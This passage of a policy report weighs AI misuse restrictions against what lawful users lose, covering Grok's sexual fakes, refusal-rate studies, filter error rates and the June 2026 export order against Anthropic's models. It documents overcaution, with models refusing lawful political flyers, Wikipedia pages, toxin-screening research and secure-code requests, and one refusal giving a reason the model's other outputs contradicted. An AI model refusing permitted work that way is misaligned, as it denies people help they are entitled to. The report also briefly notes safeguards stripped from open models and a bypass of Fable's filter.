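But it depends on opportunists having almost no chance of finding a substitute. In Commey's model, a group's total rate is the sum of the rates for its independent routes to a capability. Suppose an opportunist would see an advertisement for a nudify app once in two years on average (a rate of 0.5), hear of one from a friend at a rate of 0.3 and come across one in search results at a rate of 0.2. The total is 1.0, slightly higher than the rate for sophisticated adversaries. If opportunists cause 90% of the harm, s after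 a year falls from 94% to 37%. These rates are invented, as Commey's are, but for sexual fakes they are more plausible than a rate of zero.

The share of people a restriction stops therefore depends on how long the temptation lasts compared with the search for a substitute. A year is too long a period to use for someone who sees a stranger's photograph, thinks of a cruel joke and would have forgotten it the same day. If the impulse lasts an hour and finding a substitute takes two hours on average, the formula gives e^(−1/2), so 61% of such people would give up before they found one. If finding a substitute takes ten minutes on average, it gives e^(−6), and only about one in 400 would give up. The formula leaves out shame, cost and fear of malware, which would stop some of the others.

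This fits what happened at Grok better than a simple division between casual and committed people does. Output rose fourteenfold within days because users already had Grok at hand when the joke spread, and it fell again when X made them pay. So the effect of restricting one popular tool depends partly on how easy the alternatives are to find. If X stops Grok from undressing people in images but still shows ads for apps that do the same thing, it helps the users it has turned away find a replacement. Removing such ads and search results would make the restriction on Grok more effective, even if it had no effect on the regulars at 4chan.

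A pupil who targets a particular classmate is harder to classify. He has little skill, but his wish to humiliate her may last for weeks, long enough to find an app that will make the fake. Restrictions on a mainstream chatbot probably stop fewer people like him than people who join in a public craze, although both count as opportunists. This is a reason to doubt that what holds for Grok also holds for sexual fakes in general.

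Default safeguards on open models have a similar problem, because anyone with some skill can remove them. Commey assumes, for illustration, that sophisticated users do remove them, but that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the value of legitimate defensive work by 13%. On those figures, the safeguards are often still worth having. But if skilled people share versions without safeguards, as they do on 4chan, the safeguards will deter less opportunistic misuse as those versions spread.

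Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% where it was in the highest. The direction of this difference agrees with the inference. The percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Over the whole set, the developer's control came out best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide.

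Influence operations, at the other end of the scale, last for months or years, and a paid team has good reason to keep looking for another tool. OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia, so the operators there whose accounts it banned had presumably already got round a country block. For a group that keeps coming back, as the one behind "Stop News" did, losing an account is a recurring setback. Banning its accounts can still be worthwhile, since every return takes effort and gives the developer another chance to study the group's methods, but the developer should not count everything the group would have written as harm prevented.

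## What lawful users lose through refusals and blocked features

X's restrictions on Grok probably prevented many sexual fakes, but they also took image tools away from people who had harmed nobody. In the test from the opening section, c is the loss to each lawful user. Some of this loss comes from mistakes, when a model or filter blocks a request that the developer meant to allow. The rest is deliberate, when a developer withholds a feature from everyone because some people abuse it. Most of the research on refusals concerns political text, so there is better evidence about losses to activists than about losses to people who make pictures or write about sex and abuse.

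### Sixty-four controversial requests

In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent the same 64 requests to each of eight models, 512 in all. Every request was lawful but on a controversial topic, such as transgender athletes in women's sport, the origin of COVID-19 or responsibility for the war in Ukraine. The team asked for the arguments behind a position in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

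| Model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All requests refused | Same company's model in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% | Not tested |
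| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% | Not tested |

The six American and French models always explained the arguments for a view, but all except Grok 4 sometimes refused to help promote it. The two Chinese models sometimes refused to give arguments at all, but only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

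The team had expanded its set of requests since 2024, so the two years are not strictly comparable. The falls at Anthropic and Google are too large for this to matter much, but OpenAI's nine-point change could partly reflect the new requests. The team also chose the topics itself, wrote only in English and sent each request once. A single refusal changes a model's total by 1.6 points.

Grok 4 also came first in the think tank's wider ranking of "free-speech culture", about three months before people on X began using Grok to undress others in photographs. The ranking did not cover images. A developer can let people argue about anything in text and still block sexual edits of strangers' photographs, so the ranking is not an argument against such a narrow rule.

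### A protest flyer from Brisbane

As described earlier, Liu's team found that Chinese-developed models avoid Chinese politics. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* shows a related pattern in American models. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems criticising national leaders, institutions and governments in ten places, and repeated every request five times.

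Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. The Board sent its requests from Australia to servers mostly in the United States, so the laws of Thailand or China did not apply to the person asking. Demonstrators in Brisbane might therefore have got less help with a flyer criticising the Chinese government than with one criticising the American president.

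General caution cannot explain the gap. For both groups of countries, the models refused 41% of the Board's requests for opinions about the same authorities and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for critical material about the freer places and 30% of those about the repressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often for both groups, at 23% and 24%, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing. So developers can avoid refusing more requests about repressive places, though the two models that refused nothing also produced material involving violence more readily than the others.

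Users could not have learned the cause from the refusals themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey. One refusal included the sentence "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," but the model produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

The Board could not determine the cause either. The models may have learned associations from their training data, developers may have trained them to be cautious about certain subjects, or a company may have deliberately restricted them. Local law alone is unlikely to explain the refusals, because Taiwan protects free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Anthropic's models refused the most there, possibly because the subject is contentious in China rather than because of anything in Taiwanese law.

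Most models refused to write flyers more often than poems. The earlier test showed a similar gap between Facebook posts and arguments, so refusals most affect people who want to persuade or organise others. The Board switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, so ordinary products may refuse more often. Developers have since replaced several of the models.

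### Asking a model to repeat Wikipedia

One-off tests like these cannot show how a company's rules change over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes. Every two weeks it sends models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, each with the instruction "repeat after me". Encyclopedia text is about as neutral as writing on these subjects gets, so a refusal probably reflects the subject rather than the tone.

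In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and the older GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. Most of GPT-5's apparent improvement over GPT-4.1 comes from fewer refusals that cited the text's length. GPT-4.1 cited length in 70% of its refusals, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, both models' rates are slightly above 1%. But length may not have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although it had repeated more than 380 longer pages.

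Two of OpenAI's models began refusing more requests without any announcement from the company. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages, "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", which raised its refusal rate for the abortion category from zero to 20%. These percentages are based on very few pages, so the team repeated some requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page before.

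Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion pills that week, and Israel and Gaza were in the news. Dai and colleagues mention both as possible explanations but have no evidence that either influenced OpenAI. Their results show that a health educator could have lost access on Tuesday, without notice, to a page that had been available the week before.

### How 1% and 34% can both be right

In tests run within a few weeks of each other, GPT-5 refused to repeat 1.2% of the Wikipedia pages and refused 20% of the controversial requests. The rates differ because repeating an encyclopedia is a mild request, while developers have trained models to be wary of requests like writing a Facebook post for one side of a bitter dispute.

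Estimates of how often Llama 4 refuses also differ. Meta reported that it refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics. Calvet-Bademunt's team measured 5%, and the Oversight Board found 0% or 30% depending on the country. The same request can also get a different answer depending on what came before it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked nine models for critical opinions about institutions. All nine complied less often if they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject. Claude Opus 5's compliance fell from 29% to 11%.

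Refusal rates also depend on how a test defines a refusal. The Oversight Board counted a satirical poem with no criticism in it as a refusal. Dai's team left evasive answers out of its main rates. Rates also depend on whether the test covers the model alone or together with a separate filter, which may block requests the model would have answered.

How often a chatbot refuses a user therefore depends on what that user asks for. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests for political posts and 0.1% of everything else. Someone who asks for a political post once in every 100 requests is refused about 0.4% of the time. With the same model and rules, a campaigner who asks for one in every second request is refused about 15% of the time, almost 40 times as often.

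### Five million wrong blocks a day

The rarity of malicious requests creates a different problem for filters. Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones.

1. There are 100,000 malicious requests, and the filter stops 99,000 of them.
2. There are 999.9 million harmless requests, and the filter blocks 0.5% of them, or about five million.
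3. The filter therefore blocks about 5.1 million requests in total, of which 99,000, or 2%, are malicious.

The filter classifies almost every request correctly, but harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by nearly 10,000 to one. A small error rate on harmless requests therefore produces far more blocks than there are malicious requests in total. This is the base-rate problem. The table shows what happens with a lower error rate if the filter still catches 99% of malicious requests.

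| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks a day | Share of blocks that are correct | Wrong blocks for someone who makes ten requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 million | 2% | One every 20 days |
| 0.05% | 500,000 | 17% | One every 200 days |
| 0.005% | 50,000 | 66% | One every five and a half years |

Malicious requests make up 0.01% of all requests here, so for half of the blocks to be correct, only about 0.01% of harmless requests can be wrongly blocked.

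A filter can be worth having even if 98% of its blocks are wrong. Suppose each wrong block costs the user ten cents' worth of time to reword the request. Five million wrong blocks a day would then cost users $500,000, so the filter is worth having if each malicious request it stops would have done more than about $5 of harm. At an error rate of 0.05%, that threshold falls to 50 cents. The harm from a sexual fake of a real person is well above both thresholds, while the harm from a junk comment may be below both.

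Mistaken blocks do more harm when they lead to something worse than having to reword a request. If the company banned one account for every block, about 49 in 50 bans would hit an innocent user. Reports to the authorities raise the same problem, as Amazon's many false flags showed. A developer can reasonably let a filter stop requests even if only 2% of its blocks are correct, but it should have a person review the account before doing anything more.

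### Error rates that developers have published

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that the company's filters had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real customer traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Both figures include correct blocks, so the rates of mistaken refusals are slightly lower. The filters were built to stop help with weapons, not sexual fakes or fraud, but the results show that a developer can reach the second row of the table.

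In the newer system, described in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that needs little computing power examines the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. If, for illustration, the probe flagged 1% of harmless exchanges and the classifier wrongly confirmed 5% of those, the system would block 0.05% of harmless exchanges. Running the stronger classifier on only a few exchanges also reduces computing costs. The new system adds about 1% to them, while the old one added 23%.

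A filter that wrongly blocks few requests overall can still block many from specialists. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports tests of the earlier filter on harmless chemistry questions, in which it wrongly blocked 1.5% of an easier set and 26% of an expert-level set. Suppose one request in 1,000 came from an expert chemist, and a filter wrongly blocked 26% of those and nothing else. Its overall error rate would be only 0.026%. The paper also reports that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so the problem may shrink as filters improve.

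OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) has the most useful figures for the kinds of content discussed here. OpenAI measured how much unsafe content the video generator's safeguards stopped and how many harmless videos they blocked by mistake.

| Category | Unsafe content stopped | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content showing a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Other adult sexual content | 96.0% | 3.8% |
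| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

These error rates are much higher than 0.05%, but OpenAI used prompts that testers had written to challenge the safeguards. The harmless ones probably resembled prohibited requests more closely than ordinary requests do.

A filter with such rates could be a nuisance across a whole chatbot but reasonable on a feature for editing photographs of people, because the share of blocks that are correct depends on how common malicious requests are. At the rates for a real person's likeness, only 0.4% of blocks would be correct if one request in 10,000 were malicious. If 3% were malicious, 56% would be correct. Fontana and colleagues confirmed intimate images of real people in about 3% of the Grok conversations that produced an image.

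OpenAI's newer figures are less informative because they don't include how often harmless requests are wrongly blocked. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports that 0.52% of test prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images led to one that got past the main model's safeguards, down from 2.07% for the previous version. A filter that blocked every picture would score 0% on this test, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more harmless requests.

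### Features that nobody gets

An error rate leaves out lawful uses that the developer blocks on purpose. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI deliberately stopped users from turning one video into another and from making videos of public figures from a text prompt. It also blocked videos of any other real person unless that person had opted in. These limits protect people from being impersonated or sexualised, but they also stop a satirist from showing a prime minister slipping on a banana skin, and a teacher from having a historical film clip redrawn as a cartoon.

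The rules for ChatGPT Images 2.5 create a similar blind spot. OpenAI lists religious satire among the material its safeguards should protect against, alongside fabricated or compromising pictures of real people. Religious satire is lawful in many countries, and some people consider it an important kind of speech. When the filter blocks a cartoonist's satirical drawing, OpenAI's measure counts the block as a success and leaves out the cartoonist's loss.

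A paywall also fails to distinguish harmful from harmless use. When X limited Grok's image tools to subscribers, non-paying users who had been making harmless images lost access too. Where developers offer access in return for proof of identity, users give up privacy instead, as the section on graduated access describes.

Lawful users lose far more from a ban on all realistic video of public figures than from the narrow ban on sexual edits discussed earlier, because most of that video would never have hurt anyone.

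### Writers, researchers and survivors

Filters detect a subject more easily than a user's purpose, so the people they wrongly block tend to be those whose work involves the same subjects as the abuse.

The clearest figures on these losses concern researchers. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models had to screen biological sequences for danger, a task meant to prevent misuse. Safeguards obstructed this check, most often on the sequences standing in for toxins, which most needed screening. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 37 of the 100 harmless sequences and 57 of the 100 toxin stand-ins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and 71, respectively, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

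Security researchers had similar trouble when Anthropic released Fable in June 2026. According to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable's safeguards blocked even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that they were also triggered by requests for secure code, which helps prevent break-ins. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

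OpenAI offers developers a separate filter for checking text. Dai and colleagues ran it on their set of Wikipedia pages, and it flagged 2.4% of them, four fifths of those for violence. The flagged pages included descriptions of police dramas and a biography of Joe Biden that mentioned the car crash in which his first wife and daughter died. The team also cites an earlier audit, which found that the filter flagged more television violence than the programmes' age ratings would suggest. Crime novelists would presumably have some of their writing flagged too.

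The evidence for sex educators, abuse survivors and moderators consists of individual examples, not refusal rates. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page on medical abortion, which matters to anyone who teaches reproductive health. It also refused to repeat the page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, on the ground that it might be defamatory. A survivor who wants help with a public statement about her abuser could be refused for the same reason. GPT-5 refused to repeat the page on ethnic stereotypes because it contained stereotypes, although someone who trains moderators to recognise them needs that material.

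Survivors of self-harm may lose more than most users, judging by Sora 2's figures. Its highest rate of wrongful blocks, 5.4%, was for self-harm, so a charity making a video about recovery would be more likely to be wrongly blocked than someone making a video about politics. OpenAI also stopped 99.7% of unsafe self-harm content, the highest share of any category. It may have accepted more wrongful blocks there because it considered a missed case worse.

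Because c is an average, it hides this inequality. An abuse counsellor may give up on a tool that keeps stopping in the middle of a case, even if the average user loses only a few cents. A developer that wants to know who is hurt by its filter should publish error rates for such groups as well as the average.

### Fewer refusals and more partial answers

Developers have reasons to reduce wrongful refusals, since users who meet too many can leave. Google's and Anthropic's refusals of controversial requests fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic also loosened Fable's safeguards within two months of its release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce mistakes but still bars riskier fields such as virology and toxicology.

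Despite the complaint about secure code, Suiche thought a company should start strict and relax its limits later, rather than start loose and lose control of misuse. That is a fair approach on a hosted model, where the company can see what it blocks. But the strict limits still restrict lawful users during the first weeks of testing, and the approach depends on the company relaxing them later.

Companies have also replaced some refusals with partial answers. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced what it calls safe completions, which are meant to give as much help as is safe. When GPT-5 would not repeat the page on ethnic stereotypes, it offered a neutral summary. Anthropic's practice of passing guarded questions to a weaker model, described earlier, has the same aim. A summary may be enough for a student who wants to understand the subject, but not for an editor who needs the original words to check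 a quotation.

Partial answers also make the cost harder to measure. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested several generations of one Chinese model family on politically sensitive subjects. Refusals fell from 25% to zero across three generations, while answers became more slanted towards the Chinese government's position. An AI judge scored the slant, so the exact scores are uncertain. Anyone counting only refusals would have seen this change as progress, but a user who receives a slanted answer may be worse off than one who is refused and looks elsewhere.

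Published rules could help users tell whether a refusal is a mistake or a policy. All eight companies that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues examined publish terms of use, but most of the rules are vague. Google, for instance, banned "hateful, or harmful activities" without defining either term. Of the seven companies with a rule on hate speech, only Mistral listed exactly which groups its rule protects, and none clearly exempted journalists or researchers. Anthropic gave the most detailed definition of disinformation, but none of the seven fully explained what harm its disinformation rule is supposed to prevent.

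## Whether companies, legislatures or courts should set the limits

A vague rule does the most damage when the company that wrote it also applies it and handles complaints about it, as most AI companies do today. A legislature could write the limits instead, or courts could develop them case by case.

Companies act fastest. X first restricted Grok's image tools nine days after Elon Musk's bikini post, and restricted them again five days later. A company also sees users' requests, so it can check whether a new filter works and loosen it if it blocks too much. But X had launched the feature without an adequate block, and the women in the pictures had no say in that decision and could not remove the people who made it.

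Legislatures have a mandate from voters and can bind every developer at once, so users blocked by one developer have fewer others to turn to. But legislatures are slow. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, but platforms' duty to remove images under it began only in May 2026, four months after the surge at Grok. Legislators also have to describe products that don't exist yet, which tempts them to write broad laws.

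Courts hear both sides, give reasons and can overrule a company or a legislature. But they usually act after the harm, and only if someone has the money and patience to sue. A 15-year-old whose classmates are passing round a fake nude of her needs help that afternoon. A ruling on one product may also leave it unclear how the law applies to the next.

A legislature also has to decide what to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a long dispute between people who want rules on how AI is used, which leave developers free to experiment, and people who want rules on models, which leave users free. It finds serious objections to both, and thinks rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models. Legislatures have not had to choose for sexual fakes, because they can act at several points between the tool that makes a fake and the person who views it.

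### Laws on sharing, making and supplying

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

The Act's two-day deadline for removing a picture is slow compared with the speed of a popular generator, and it starts only after a victim has found the picture and complained. At the rate estimated by The New York Times, Grok would produce about 400,000 sexualised images of women in two days. The Act also gives platforms a reason to remove too much, since it protects them when they take down a lawful picture in good faith, but they can be penalised for leaving up an unlawful one. Researchers found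 no quick fall in activity on three specialist forums after the House vote, as an earlier section described.

England and Wales have gone further by making it an offence, since February 2026, to create a sexual fake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The ban on requests could apply to people who ask for fakes on boards like the one on 4chan, though it is hard to enforce when everyone involved is anonymous.

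Other laws target the tools. Legislation that the British government introduced in February 2025 creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers a model further trained on abuse images, but not a general image model that could be misused to produce them. In November 2025, the government proposed letting authorised testers, such as developers and child-protection charities, check whether models can produce CSAM. Without that permission, a tester would commit a crime if a safeguard failed and the model produced such an image.

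British ministers also promised in December 2025 to ban nudification tools, and the European Union's ban has just taken effect. It is hard to define which products such a ban should cover. It probably misses a general product like Grok if it covers only products designed to undress people, but it would include most image editors if it covered every product capable of it. For general products, a duty to take reasonable precautions makes more sense than a ban.

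The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done so before adding Grok's functions to its service in Europe. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can examine what X did before launch instead of judging millions of pictures one by one. But X had already restricted Grok twice by the time the investigation began, and these duties do not apply to small nudify websites.

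### American rulings on election fakes

Laws against political deepfakes have done much worse in American courts. In 2024, California banned people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content in the months around a vote, and required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged the restrictions in court.

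A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the ban in October 2024 and struck down both laws in August 2025. In his view, the ban restricted political speech based on its content when narrower remedies would have been enough. The duty on platforms conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In January 2025, another federal judge refused to block a similar Minnesota law, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

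Sexual images of real people are easier to regulate. The highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing intimate photographs without consent, largely to protect privacy. The comparison with AI-generated images is imperfect because a fake does not reveal a real private fact. But it does attach a real person's face to a sexual act she never agreed to, and banning it does not remove any argument from public debate.

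American courts have limited how far the law can punish CSAM that shows no real child. In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show children, partly because making them involved no abuse. Obscene images remain illegal, but in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, relying on a 1969 ruling about private possession. The government appealed, and other charges, including producing and distributing the images, went ahead. A developer can refuse all requests for such images without waiting for courts to decide which ones the state may punish.

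### Whether weights are speech

The law is less settled on restricting open weights, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and publishing a file of numbers may or may not count as speech. The best-known precedent is an export-control case from the 1990s, in which the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

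*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that model weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" themselves because they are models of expressive activity. A court that accepted this would apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction survives only if it serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly designed to achieve it.

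Other arguments start from what models produce. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) relies on people's right to receive information from any source and companies' right to make editorial choices about training data and guardrails. The companies' right protects strict developers as much as permissive ones, so it would also count against a law ordering companies to refuse less. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that ChatGPT can name a favourite Beatle even if nobody at OpenAI shares that preference, and that such an answer is hard to describe as one human communicating with another. The article still accepts that some AI laws could violate the First Amendment.

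A narrow rule on sexual fakes could survive even if courts treat AI models as speech. In 2001, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model trained to undress people in images. A general licensing requirement for powerful open models is more vulnerable to challenge because it would delay a great deal of lawful use. According to Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models.

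Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, if only because a court that decided weights are speech could strike down a scheme without them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think weights are probably not protected, yet they still class limits on open release, and even on API access, as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication.

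American law already has a standard set of protections for such restraints. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and in 1965 the Supreme Court set conditions for schemes of that kind. Applied to weights, they would work roughly like this:

1. The law states precisely what an agency can refuse to license, so that officials cannot reject a model because they dislike its politics.
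2. The agency has a short, fixed time to decide.
3. If it wants to block the release, it has to go to court and prove its case. The developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.
4. The court rules quickly.

The first condition comes from related cases on permits for marches. The second suits model weights less well than films. A cinema can stop showing a film, but nobody can recall a model that was released because the agency missed its deadline. The period therefore has to be long enough for proper tests, and the agency needs staff who can finish them on time. Even if weights turn out not to be speech, these protections would still help developers, and the government would lose little except the freedom to act without giving reasons.

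### Eighteen days in June

The government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 had almost none of these protections. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. In response to the letter, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

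Lutnick cited foreign espionage as his reason. Reuters saw his letter, and iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that it described an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern using or obtaining the models. Anthropic complained the same evening that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick named a danger without describing the evidence for it.

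Officials and their allies gave several explanations afterwards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and the company's. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. That is a reason to delay any strong model, however good its safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

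Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers had found a way round a safeguard, but reports that several weaker models, including competitors', could do the same things without a workaround. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

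Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Lawful users still faced limits afterwards because Anthropic added a stricter filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often.

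The legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China. But Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export law to the mere use of a model.

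The main legal question is whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of a hosted model never receives its weights or source code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could answer that rivals can use a model's replies to train a copy. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs even though someone could laboriously work out the source code from them. It also describes the order's scope as odd, because the order covered every foreign national while the rule behind it concerns military intelligence in particular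 countries.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, at least to controls on dangerous outputs, because the rules define technology broadly enough to include information needed to build a controlled item. A ban on all foreign use is harder to defend. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June.

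In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told the House committee that private letters of this kind need no interagency review. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

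A government can therefore shut down a hosted model worldwide within hours, without first publishing a reason or persuading a judge. The threat also remains after the order ends. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with its voluntary scheme for testing models before release, Kessler replied that companies now know the government has "tools" at its disposal. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its models. A scheme is less voluntary when a company that refuses to join could lose its main product, though early testing may well be a good idea.

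Almost everyone in the dispute thinks the government should have some power to block AI models. Anthropic itself wants officials to be able to block unsafe models under a clear, fair and transparent law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls for a standard way to evaluate models and for remedies in proportion to the fault. The government could, for instance, have given Anthropic a week to fix the filter, or required it to switch off only Fable's help with security work.

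### Export controls after the weights are public

The same letter would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published Fable's weights, because nobody could have switched off the copies. American export rules also exempt software that its maker has published. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track, such as a shipment with serial numbers. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) is a little more hopeful and thinks the controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

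The most obvious time to restrict a model is before publication, when the company still holds the only copy. Later, a government can control the chips that people need to run or retrain a large model, or act against companies that sell services around a free one. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Chinese companies that give weights away and make money from the products around them, sales that a government could block. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected Washington to put some Chinese technology companies on its trade blacklist and reported that Beijing was considering export limits. China's draft rules followed in October, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt technology already public through open-source releases.

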